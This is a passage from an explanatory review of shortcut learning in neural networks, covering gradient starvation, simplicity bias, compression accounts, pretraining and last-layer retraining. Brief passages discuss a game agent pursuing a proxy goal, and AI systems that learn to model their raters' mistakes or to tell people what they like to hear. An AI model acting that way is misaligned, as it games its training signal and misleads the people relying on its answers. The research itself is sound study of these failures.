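where m is the margin, the network's output score counted as positive if it favours the right class and negative if it favours the wrong one. The slope of this curve determines how strongly the example pushes on the parameters. Its size is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the network is undecided, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and about 0.007 at a margin of 5.

Suppose a network learns to detect grass quickly and a cow's outline slowly, and every training picture of a cow contains both. Each picture starts with a weight of 0.5. The network soon learns to detect grass, which raises the margin on these pictures to 5 and cuts their weight by a factor of about 75. Progress on the outline then almost stops, because the network has to learn it from the same pictures. Learning to detect grass has removed most of the error that would have trained the network to detect the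 outline, without training ever comparing the two features and choosing between them.

Pictures that the fast feature misclassifies keep a high weight. A picture of a cow on a beach with a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.993, as much as 148 pictures of cows on grass combined, each with a margin of 5. So whether the network goes on to learn the outline depends heavily on how many such misclassified pictures are in the training data.

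Pezeshki and colleagues simplify the network considerably in their proof. They assume two classes, two features whose learning is coupled, a penalty on large parameters, and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. Under these assumptions, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's response to the other feature at the end of training, so starvation does more than delay the learning of that feature. They also give a small demonstration with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual regularisation methods did not restore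 the curved boundary.

If large margins keep a network from learning the slower features, discouraging large margins should help. The team tested this by adding a penalty on the square of the output score. In one test, networks had to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. A standard ResNet-50 classified 94.6% of all pictures correctly, but only 40.4% of those of blond men. With a version of the penalty, it classified 83.2% of the pictures of blond men correctly, and its overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. This is good evidence for the mechanism in real photographs, although the penalty had four settings that the team tuned for the task.

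A network trained with the penalty may still learn the shortcut. In another experiment, on coloured digits, colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. Yet both networks followed the colour when tested on coloured squares without digits. The penalised network was much less confident in its colour-based predictions, so when a digit was present, its shape outweighed the colour. Simplicity wasn't the only reason the ordinary network relied on colour. Wrong labels in the experiment limited shape to 75% accuracy, so colour was also the better guide in training. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the situation to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but once a network has learned them, training no longer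 pushes it to learn chess.

### A proof for the XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result without treating the network as linear. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard optimiser.) Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, so it depends on whether they differ. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third input is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random. The intended feature, the XOR of the first two inputs, is always right, while the shortcut is simpler but less reliable.

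The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, with both layers trained at once on the logistic loss, using a large batch of fresh examples at every step. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, so counterexamples to the shortcut become vanishingly rare. Under these conditions, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on the counterexamples. This holds even after enough training that the network would have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

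In a very short opening phase of training, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, and the network soon returns the third input as its answer. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but the shortcut weights start out larger by a factor of about √d. Starvation occurs in the last phase, which takes up most of training. By then the margins on ordinary examples are large, which slows the growth of the shortcut weights and almost completely suppresses that of the XOR weights.

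Only the last phase requires counterexamples to be vanishingly rare. In simulations with 100 inputs and more frequent counterexamples, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. Where counterexamples were common enough, the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, with some units computing XOR and others still computing the shortcut. For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which XOR grows once the shortcut has levelled off:

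2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This comes to 0.40 when 10% of examples are counterexamples, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The network does learn from rare counterexamples, but slowly. In this model, the network generally learns the shortcut first, but it ends up with the shortcut alone only when the correlation is almost perfect or training stops too soon.

### Why networks generalise at all

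Simplicity bias can be a defect, but it is also a leading explanation of why neural networks work on new data. They often have more parameters than training examples, and they can memorise even random labels. The small network with 128 possible inputs was trained on 64 of them. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random would on average do no better than chance on the other 64.

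Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the bias towards short descriptions is the fundamental reason trained networks do better than this. The claim was hard to test because nobody could change the bias much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did so using networks whose units use the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve. In these networks, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias. The team compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, but when the target function was simple, the one with the weaker bias made many more errors on unseen inputs. On very complex targets, both did badly.

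The strength of the bias matters so much because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of any one function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth and leaves each level of complexity about equally likely before training. In the weakly biased network, each of the simplest functions is still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the network remains far more likely to produce one of them. Mingard and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

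A preference for low frequencies can also protect against noise. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the targets for a digit-recognition task, the network learned the true pattern first. Its error on clean targets fell, then rose again as the network began to fit the noise.

A simplicity bias helps networks generalise only because the patterns in the world are fairly simple too. Mingard and colleagues point out that all learners do equally badly when their performance is averaged over all possible target functions. They also explain only why networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others, and they expect the optimiser to add other important biases in large language models.

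A stronger simplicity bias can both help and hurt the same network. Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain fully connected networks on noisy parities. The Transformers coped better with noise but struggled to learn complex, highly predictive features, even with plenty of data. Paren attributes both results to the Transformers' stronger simplicity bias, although the two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings.

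Removing the bias would therefore be a poor remedy for shortcuts, since a network without it would be more likely to memorise its examples than to find the intended feature. The bias causes trouble when a feature simpler than the intended one also fits the data. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly expect gradient starvation to protect a network from overfitting as long as the dominant feature still works on new data.

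### From synthetic data to real tasks

With synthetic data, experimenters know exactly which features are present, so they can establish that a network ignored one it could have learned. Synthetic data can't establish how often real tasks have the same structure, and Shah and colleagues describe the wider relevance of their findings as a conjecture. To explain real shortcuts, they also have to hypothesize that the spurious features in real data are simpler than the intended ones. That is plausible when a network recognizes cows by the grass around them, but their experiments don't test it.

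The proofs are also limited to networks with one hidden layer or, in the case of gradient starvation, to networks simplified to be linear in their parameters. The evidence for ordinary deep networks is experimental.

Networks trained on photographs also show a milder bias than those trained on slabs. In the cue-conflict experiment, ResNet-50 still sometimes chose shape over texture. On CelebA, a network that judged hair colour only by whether the person was a man or a woman would have got every blond man wrong, but the ordinary ResNet-50 got 40% of them right. One likely reason is that correlations in real data have exceptions, which continue to influence training after the easy examples have largely stopped doing so. Features in photographs also overlap, so a network that learns one often learns part of another.

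In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) tried to narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by defining simplicity bias without naming the features in advance. By their definition, a network has the bias if its output depends on only a few directions in input space, although the remaining directions contain enough information to train another accurate network. They prove that infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer develop this bias on a broad class of data, in which a linear boundary on one feature separates the classes, any number of other features need more complicated boundaries, and all the features are independent within each class.

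They then found the same dependence on a few directions in networks trained on Imagenette, a small set of photographs drawn from ImageNet, and on pictures of water birds and land birds. So networks can leave useful information unused in real images too. But a direction in the space of inputs could correspond to the background, the bird's beak or a mixture of the two, so we can't tell from this result whether the directions the network uses are shortcuts, or whether it leaves out the intended feature.

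## How ease of extraction and amount of data decide which feature is used

Simplicity bias explains why a network uses the easier of two features when both fit the training data equally well. In real data, features usually differ in reliability too. Grass indicates a cow most of the time, while the animal's outline nearly always does. To predict which feature a network will use, we need to know how much less reliable the easier feature can be before the network uses the harder one, and whether this changes as the training set grows.

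### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it, regardless of how well it predicts the label.

Their synthetic data let them set each property independently. Every example starts as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature, and the sign of each number indicates one of two classes. If a feature's sign matches the label in 90% of examples, its predictivity is 0.9. They then multiply each number by an amplification factor, spread it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the two results. The network receives only this list of 100 numbers. A strongly amplified feature accounts for more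 of the list, much as a large background accounts for more of a photograph. They can also make a feature less available by first passing it through several layers of a random network, which they call nesting.

A network that makes some use of the shortcut isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, because both features carry information about the label and the best possible classifier may combine them. So the team measures how far a network departs from that classifier:

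shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance measures which feature a classifier follows when tested on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. It is 1 if the answers follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the intended feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. A positive shortcut bias means that a network relies on the shortcut more than the data justify, but the network may still follow the intended feature more than the shortcut. For example, if the optimal classifier's reliance is −0.6 and a network's is −0.1, the network's shortcut bias is 0.5.

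In the main experiments, the intended feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally reliable, the networks preferred it if it was more available. With enough amplification, they could prefer it even when it was less reliable, for example when it was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplification of the intended feature. At those levels of reliability, the optimal classifier in this experiment gives the intended feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

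Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs however many layers they have, had almost none. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs (which output zero when their input is negative), was enough to produce the bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derive this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their analysis, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

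a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. For the features above, μ is 1.28 at 90% and 1.04 at 85%, so the less reliable feature would come out ahead once its amplification was 1.24 times that of the other. The formula gives the direction of the preference but says little about its strength, and the derivation replaces the ReLU network's behaviour with an approximation and assumes that examples of the same class vary very little.

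The effect also appears in images. The team trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. When both features were equally predictive, enlarging the circle increased the network's bias towards it. A circle with four times as many pixels as the square produced a bias even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so the size effect may partly explain why networks rely on them.

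A test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, supports this explanation. In the training pictures, the bird indicated the right class 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all raised that accuracy. Each change made the background smaller or less visible while leaving the task the same.

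### Why some features are learned faster

How available a feature is depends partly on how much it varies across the raw data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance, which are often colours or backgrounds. In its version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour matches the label 90% of the time, differences between the colour groups account for about 25% of the variation in the pixels.

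Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a more general account of learning speed. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a function that takes two inputs and measures how much a training step on one of them would change the network's output on the other. For very wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant throughout training. Researchers can then split the network's output into patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions, each of which training learns at its own rate. With a squared-error loss, the error remaining in a pattern after time t is proportional to

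e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ, the pattern's eigenvalue, sets how fast the network learns it. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network will have removed 99% of the error in the first by the time it has removed 37% of the error in the second.

Lim and colleagues treat these patterns as the network's features. They analyse which ones have large eigenvalues in a linear network on data that fall into clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. Other things being equal, patterns that point towards the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. A shortcut that holds for most of the training data creates large clusters, so the network learns it early.

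Slower features could still catch up if training lasted long enough. But Lim and colleagues find that the fast ones keep an advantage even when training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%, both with m = 1. If V is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster has about five times the influence. If V is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the sizes of the clusters hardly matter.

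This qualifies the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues' derivation assumes very little variance within each class, and the classes in their data were not divided into large and small clusters. Linear networks can also favour shortcuts if the data form clusters of unequal size and vary a good deal within them, as photographs do.

The same analysis is relevant to gradient starvation because it shows that large margins cannot be the whole cause of shortcuts. Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong penalty on large output scores gives a linear network the same decision boundary as squared-error training. That boundary still favours the large clusters.

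To test the account on photographs, the researchers measured how closely different labellings of the Waterbirds and CelebA pictures matched the fast patterns of a pretrained ResNet-18. Labels based on a shortcut matched better than the true labels. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because they chose the shortcut labels by looking at which mistakes the network made. A small experiment on digits avoids that problem. They put a patch in the corner of some images as a shortcut, and its measured availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7.

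### Choosing the cheapest rule

These experiments hold the number of training examples fixed. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of what happens as that number grows. They treat learning as compression. If you wanted to send someone the labels for a set of pictures they already have, you could send every label separately, or you could send a rule for predicting the labels, along with the information needed to correct its errors. A complicated rule takes more bits to send, but if it predicts well, the corrections take fewer.

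If a rule gives the right label a probability q, that label costs −log₂ q bits. This is 1 bit when the rule is only guessing between two classes and 0.15 bits when it gives the right one a probability of 90%. Some of this cost is unavoidable if the labels are partly random, so the theory counts only the excess over the best possible predictions. The learner then chooses the rule with the lowest total:

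total cost = model cost + N × excess cost per label

where N is the number of training examples. The model cost is paid once, while the cost of poor predictions grows with every example.

For example, suppose that a rule based on grass takes 200 bits to describe and 0.3 excess bits to encode each label, while a rule based on the cow's outline takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.05 excess bits per label. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 500 bits for grass and 2,050 for the outline, so the learner uses grass. The outline rule takes 1,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per label, so the two totals are equal, at 2,360 bits, after 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200 examples. With any more data, the outline rule has the smaller total.

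To apply the theory to a network, the researchers have to measure how hard a rule is for that network to learn. They train the network on larger and larger samples in which only one feature predicts the label. At each size, they record how far its loss on new examples exceeds the loss it will reach once it has fully learned the rule, and they add up these differences. The total is low for a rule that the network can learn from a few examples. It differs from the length of the shortest program for the rule, because amplifying a feature 64-fold would hardly change that program but could greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs.

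Marty and colleagues tested the theory on their own version of Colored MNIST, in which a small network decides whether a digit is at least 5. In one setting, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour did so 75% of the time. The network relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. The team varied how reliable and how complex the features were, both in this setting and in a second one with another kind of cue. Across these combinations, the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which the network's main feature actually changed.

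That is a strong result, because the theory uses measurements from networks trained on each feature separately to predict what happens when the features compete. But the networks had only two hidden layers and were trained on 32 × 32 images, and the researchers knew in advance which features to measure. The theory also predicts a sudden switch from one feature to another, because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of features. The real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the predicted switching point.

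### When more data does not help

The break-even point exists only because the outline predicts better than the grass. If both needed the same number of extra bits per label, the total description using the grass rule would stay 1,800 bits shorter however many examples of the same kind the learner saw, so more of them would never force a switch. The coin game is such a case, because running to the right and going for the coin earned the same reward in every training level. Adding a million more levels with the coin at the end would give the agent no reason to prefer the coin.

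What helps is data in which the two rules disagree. Suppose that the intended rule is always right, that it still costs 1,800 bits more than the shortcut, and that the shortcut fails on a known share of examples. The theory then gives these break-even points:

| Share of examples that contradict the shortcut | Excess cost of the shortcut, bits per label | Examples needed for a switch | Contradicting examples among them |
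|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 3,800 | 380 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 22,300 | 220 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 158,000 | 160 |
| None | 0 | No switch | None |

When counterexamples are rarer, the learner needs far more data overall but fewer counterexamples, because it relies more on the shortcut and so incurs a larger loss each time the shortcut fails. A few hundred counterexamples are enough in this illustration, but a real network might memorise them as exceptions, as many of Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done with their noisy linear feature.

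The theory may also explain why those networks kept the less reliable feature when they had enough data to learn a better one. If a network can learn a feature from N examples with two classes, encoding that feature takes at most about N bits. But if switching to it saves only 0.1 bits per label, saving N bits takes 10N examples. So a network can have enough data to learn the intended feature when no other feature competes with it, but too little for the switch to save more bits than the feature takes to encode.

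Large datasets can also lead a learner away from the intended rule. In the cow example, a third rule could identify each farm from small details of the fences and light and store which animals live there. This rule takes 30,000 bits to describe but needs no extra bits per training label. The outline rule takes 2,000 bits plus 0.05 per label, so the third rule needs fewer bits in total after 560,000 examples. The learner would use grass up to 7,200 examples, the outline from there to 560,000, and beyond that the details of particular farms, which would fail on a new farm.

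Marty and colleagues produced this second switch in their experiment. They changed 15% of the labels at random, so a network using only the digit's shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The pictures came from two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings. Each environment had its own 50 patterns, one of which appeared in the last column of pixels of each picture. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which environment a picture came from, interpret its colour and get every label right. The network relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, and less on larger datasets as it began to use the patterns. With more patterns, the second switch came later, as the theory predicts.

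This happens only if the complex cues predict the training labels better than the intended rule does. When the labels are accurate and the intended feature fully determines them, no other rule can do better. The danger is greater when labels or rewards contain errors that a learner can predict. For instance, if the people who rate an AI system's answers make consistent mistakes, the rule that best fits a very large set of ratings may model the raters, even if "give a good answer" is simpler. Researchers who consider only proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal would miss this one.

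### When a stronger shortcut helps

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes a case in which balancing the training data made things worse. Balancing is a common remedy that makes the shortcut right no more often than chance. It follows the same logic as the compression account, under which making a shortcut less reliable should always make the intended rule more attractive.

Their networks are small transformers that read five whole numbers between 0 and 19 and decide whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to report whether the largest number is odd or even. The researchers vary the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer, then test the networks on examples in which it is always wrong. They count a run as a success if the network gets all 2,048 test examples right at any of the regular checks during training. The table shows how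 many runs out of 30 succeeded for two of the designs. An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that selects which inputs to draw on.

| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The smaller network behaves as the usual account of shortcuts would suggest, but the larger one does best with the most misleading data. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation, which involves the same loss of signal as gradient starvation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the 10% of examples that contradict it supply most of the gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the parameters. They expect the gradient from this minority to be at least nine times that from the majority, based on the numbers of examples alone. By the end of training, it was 16.8 times as large on average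 in the larger network. The larger network, with two layers, apparently has enough capacity to learn the intended calculation from this gradient, while the smaller one, with one layer, keeps using the shortcut.

At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, so it can't explain why the larger network fails to learn the sum rule within the training time. The rule is a kind of parity, which is hard for networks to learn. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the same design succeeded in every run on balanced data. The shortcut in this task is also part of the correct calculation, because whether a sum is odd depends on whether the largest number is odd and whether the rest add up to an odd number. Detecting a meadow, by contrast, is not part of recognising the cow in front of it. The result may therefore apply mainly when the shortcut is a step towards the intended rule.

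Imbalance also helped in three other tasks. In one, the network had to give the remainder when the sum of the numbers is divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. The larger network succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time and in 93% when it was right 15% of the time, but in none when it was right a third of the time, which is chance. A second layer helped less consistently. When the shortcut was instead the remainder of the largest number, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%.

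With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network reached a perfect score at 90% imbalance, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the score the shortcut gives. A network that has learned the intended rule can therefore lose it, even if the training data stay the same.

The compression theory compares only finished rules. It doesn't predict whether training can find the rule that compresses the data best, or whether a network has to learn one rule before it can learn another.

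### How pretraining changes the costs

Most of these experiments start from random parameters, whereas large AI systems are first pretrained on a very large and varied collection of data, then fine-tuned for a particular task. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits the intended rule needs, because the network has already learned much of the relevant structure. In the cow example, if pretraining reduced the outline rule from 2,000 bits to 400, the break-even point would fall from 7,200 examples to 800. If it reduced the outline rule to 150 bits, fewer than the grass rule needs, the learner would use the outline from the start, even if both rules gave the same answer on every training picture.

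*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives such an effect for a simple network in which each input has its own pair of weights. Fine-tuning this network is equivalent to finding the solution that fits the data with the smallest total penalty, and pretraining can lower the penalty on the features it used. The size of this reduction depends on the size of the starting weights in each layer. With some starting weights, pretraining does not change which solution fine-tuning finds.

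*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) shows the trade-off more directly. It measures how hard a feature is to extract in much the same way as Marty and colleagues later measured model cost. Lovering, Jha and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on rows of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the shortcut once counterexamples made up only 0.1% of its training data. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits to extract, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. Pretrained language models followed the same pattern on 20 grammar tasks. The easier the intended feature was to extract after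 pretraining, compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples they needed.

More pretraining can reverse a model's preference for one feature over another. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes that differed in two ways. In one task, for example, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing", and only those sentences contained the word "the", so a model could learn either the grammatical rule about the verb or the shortcut of looking for "the". The model pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched to the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched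 when between 0.3% and 1% of the training sentences contradicted the shortcut, and the models pretrained on 1 billion words switched at between 0.1% and 0.3%.

The public version often learned the grammatical rule even when the training data contained no counterexamples to the shortcut, and it usually did so when the shortcut was the word "the". This is evidence against the idea that a network will always use the superficial feature if the training data allow it. But that model still learned superficial rules much of the time, and the models in general strongly favoured rules based on capital letters over grammatical ones.

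Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar trade-off when the training signal was a reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews, and rewarded it for positive text if the prompt had a certain feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task that feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. When the two always coincided in training, the model did better on prompts with only one of them if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. The model needed more counterexamples when that feature was harder to extract. They had to make up 1% of the training prompts in one task, and 5% and 50% in two more difficult ones.

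The 50% figure probably overstates what the model learned. On that task it may write negative text whatever the prompt, which earns full reward whenever the intended feature is absent. The experiment tests which feature of the prompt determines the model's behaviour. It therefore extends the findings on classifiers to reward-based training, but it does not show that the model pursues a goal.

Pretraining can make shortcuts easier to extract too. A model that has read a lot of human writing has probably learned much about honesty, but also about what people like to hear, and the theory gives no reason to expect that honesty will be easier to extract. In vision, Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining reduced the problem without removing it. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to classify birds. The network still relied more on the background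 when the background was large and clear.

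## Whether the intended feature is missing or only unused

A network that mislabels a cow on a beach may have learned to represent pastures but not cows, or it may represent cows well but give more weight to pastures. The mistake looks the same either way, but an engineer would have to teach the network a new feature in the first case and only reweight its existing features in the second.

### Backgrounds, hospitals and shared words

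The camera-trap results of Beery and colleagues fit both explanations, and the background wasn't the only thing that changed between locations. To isolate the background, Xiao and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of pictures from nine broad ImageNet classes and put them on random backgrounds in one test set and plain black in another. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fitted a new final layer to the unaltered pictures, and tested the network on both sets. It still recognised most of the objects, classifying 92% correctly on black and 86% on random backgrounds, so a misleading background did more harm than a missing one.

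The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019, makes the correlation much stronger. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, whatever scene they are pasted onto. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) give the number of training pictures in each group in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
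| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these pictures, so a network that looked only at the background would score 95% on similar data but get every water bird on land wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 98.1% on average and 74.9% on its worst group. It evidently recognised most birds on the wrong background, but far fewer than 98.1% of them.

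Similar problems occur in medicine. Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differ between hospitals. A token identifies the hospital, which helps to predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at some hospitals than others. Izmailov and colleagues describe another case, in which networks trained to detect a collapsed lung learn to detect the chest drain, a tube doctors use to treat it. Of the 504 patients with a collapsed lung in the validation data, 300 already had a drain. The networks do much worse on patients who have not yet received one.

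In language, a common shortcut is to count shared words. MultiNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the two sentences share many words, the second usually follows. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS in 2019 to expose models that rely on this. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't follow from it. Guessing scores 50%. According to Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, BERT scores about 52% on HANS after ordinary training on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa, a model of the same design with much more pretraining, scores 74%. (Both models date from before 2020, so these scores say little about current systems.)

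Ravuru and Srivastava also tested which surface patterns each model relied on. They had GPT-4o remove a pattern from a sentence pair with a minimal edit that kept the logical relation, then measured how much the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model relied on it, so a model does not necessarily use a pattern that is strongly correlated with the label.

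### How an easy feature suppresses a harder one

All of these tests measure what a network's output depends on. Hermann and Lampinen instead tested whether a feature the network neglects can still be read from its internal activity. They trained networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, then tried to decode both. When the features were shape and colour, a linear decoder could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of the upper layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than before training, when the weights were random, although shape alone was enough to solve the task.

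The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matched how easily the decoder could read each feature from an untrained network, which suggests a way to predict, with little compute, which of several equally good features a network will favour.

A more abstract experiment gave a clearer case of a missing feature. Each input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of the row, while the hard feature required the network to combine inputs from the second half nonlinearly, as in the XOR problem. The researchers kept the hard feature's agreement with the label at 90% of examples and varied the easy feature's. Even when the easy feature agreed with the label in only 80% of examples, the network relied on it more than on the hard one.

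The decoder could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. Yet individual inputs from the second half of the row could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept much of the information needed for the hard feature without computing the feature itself, which can fairly be called a crude concept. But it was trained on only 256 examples, without pretraining, and according to Marty and colleagues' compression account, these conditions favour the easy feature.

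Researchers can also miss a feature that is present. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy feature and a harder one, and its overall pattern of activity closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Comparing the two patterns would have wrongly suggested that the first network had learned only the easy feature.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks trained on more realistic data also lose the intended feature, using a method called deep feature reweighting. In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The researchers first train the whole network on the biased data as usual. They then discard the last layer, freeze the others, and fit a new last layer to a small dataset in which every group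 is the same size. For Waterbirds, this dataset contains 133 pictures from each of the four groups. Half the birds of each type now appear on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

The table shows the effect on four standard tasks, with average accuracy weighted by the size of each group in the training data.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
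|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond or not | Man or woman | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The method can succeed only if the frozen layers already represent the intended feature. The new layer computes a weighted sum of their outputs, so it can change how much each output counts but can't learn to detect a beak or a webbed foot from pixels. If it can tell water birds from land birds on any background, those outputs must already distinguish the birds in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to use.

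Another test on Waterbirds led to the same conclusion without any retraining. The researchers replaced the scenery in the test pictures with plain grey and kept the original last layer. A network trained on the usual mixture then scored 93.7% on its worst group. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94%, compared with only 38.4% when the backgrounds were there. A network trained entirely on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

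So even the original networks used the bird. A network's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, and in the pictures it got wrong, the background usually contributed more. The bird can also be the shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to label the background instead, with the bird always matching it, the networks scored 36.1% on their worst group with the bird present and 92.7% with it removed.

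### Where the feature came from

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, before they trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues so skipped the Waterbirds training and fitted a last layer to the pretrained ResNet-50. This network scored 88.2% on its worst group, compared with 92.9% for one that had trained on Waterbirds first. For ConvNeXt, a larger network, the scores were 94.0% and 94.3%. Success on Waterbirds therefore shows that the biased training left an existing representation of birds largely intact, but it is little evidence about whether a network would learn such a representation from the biased data.

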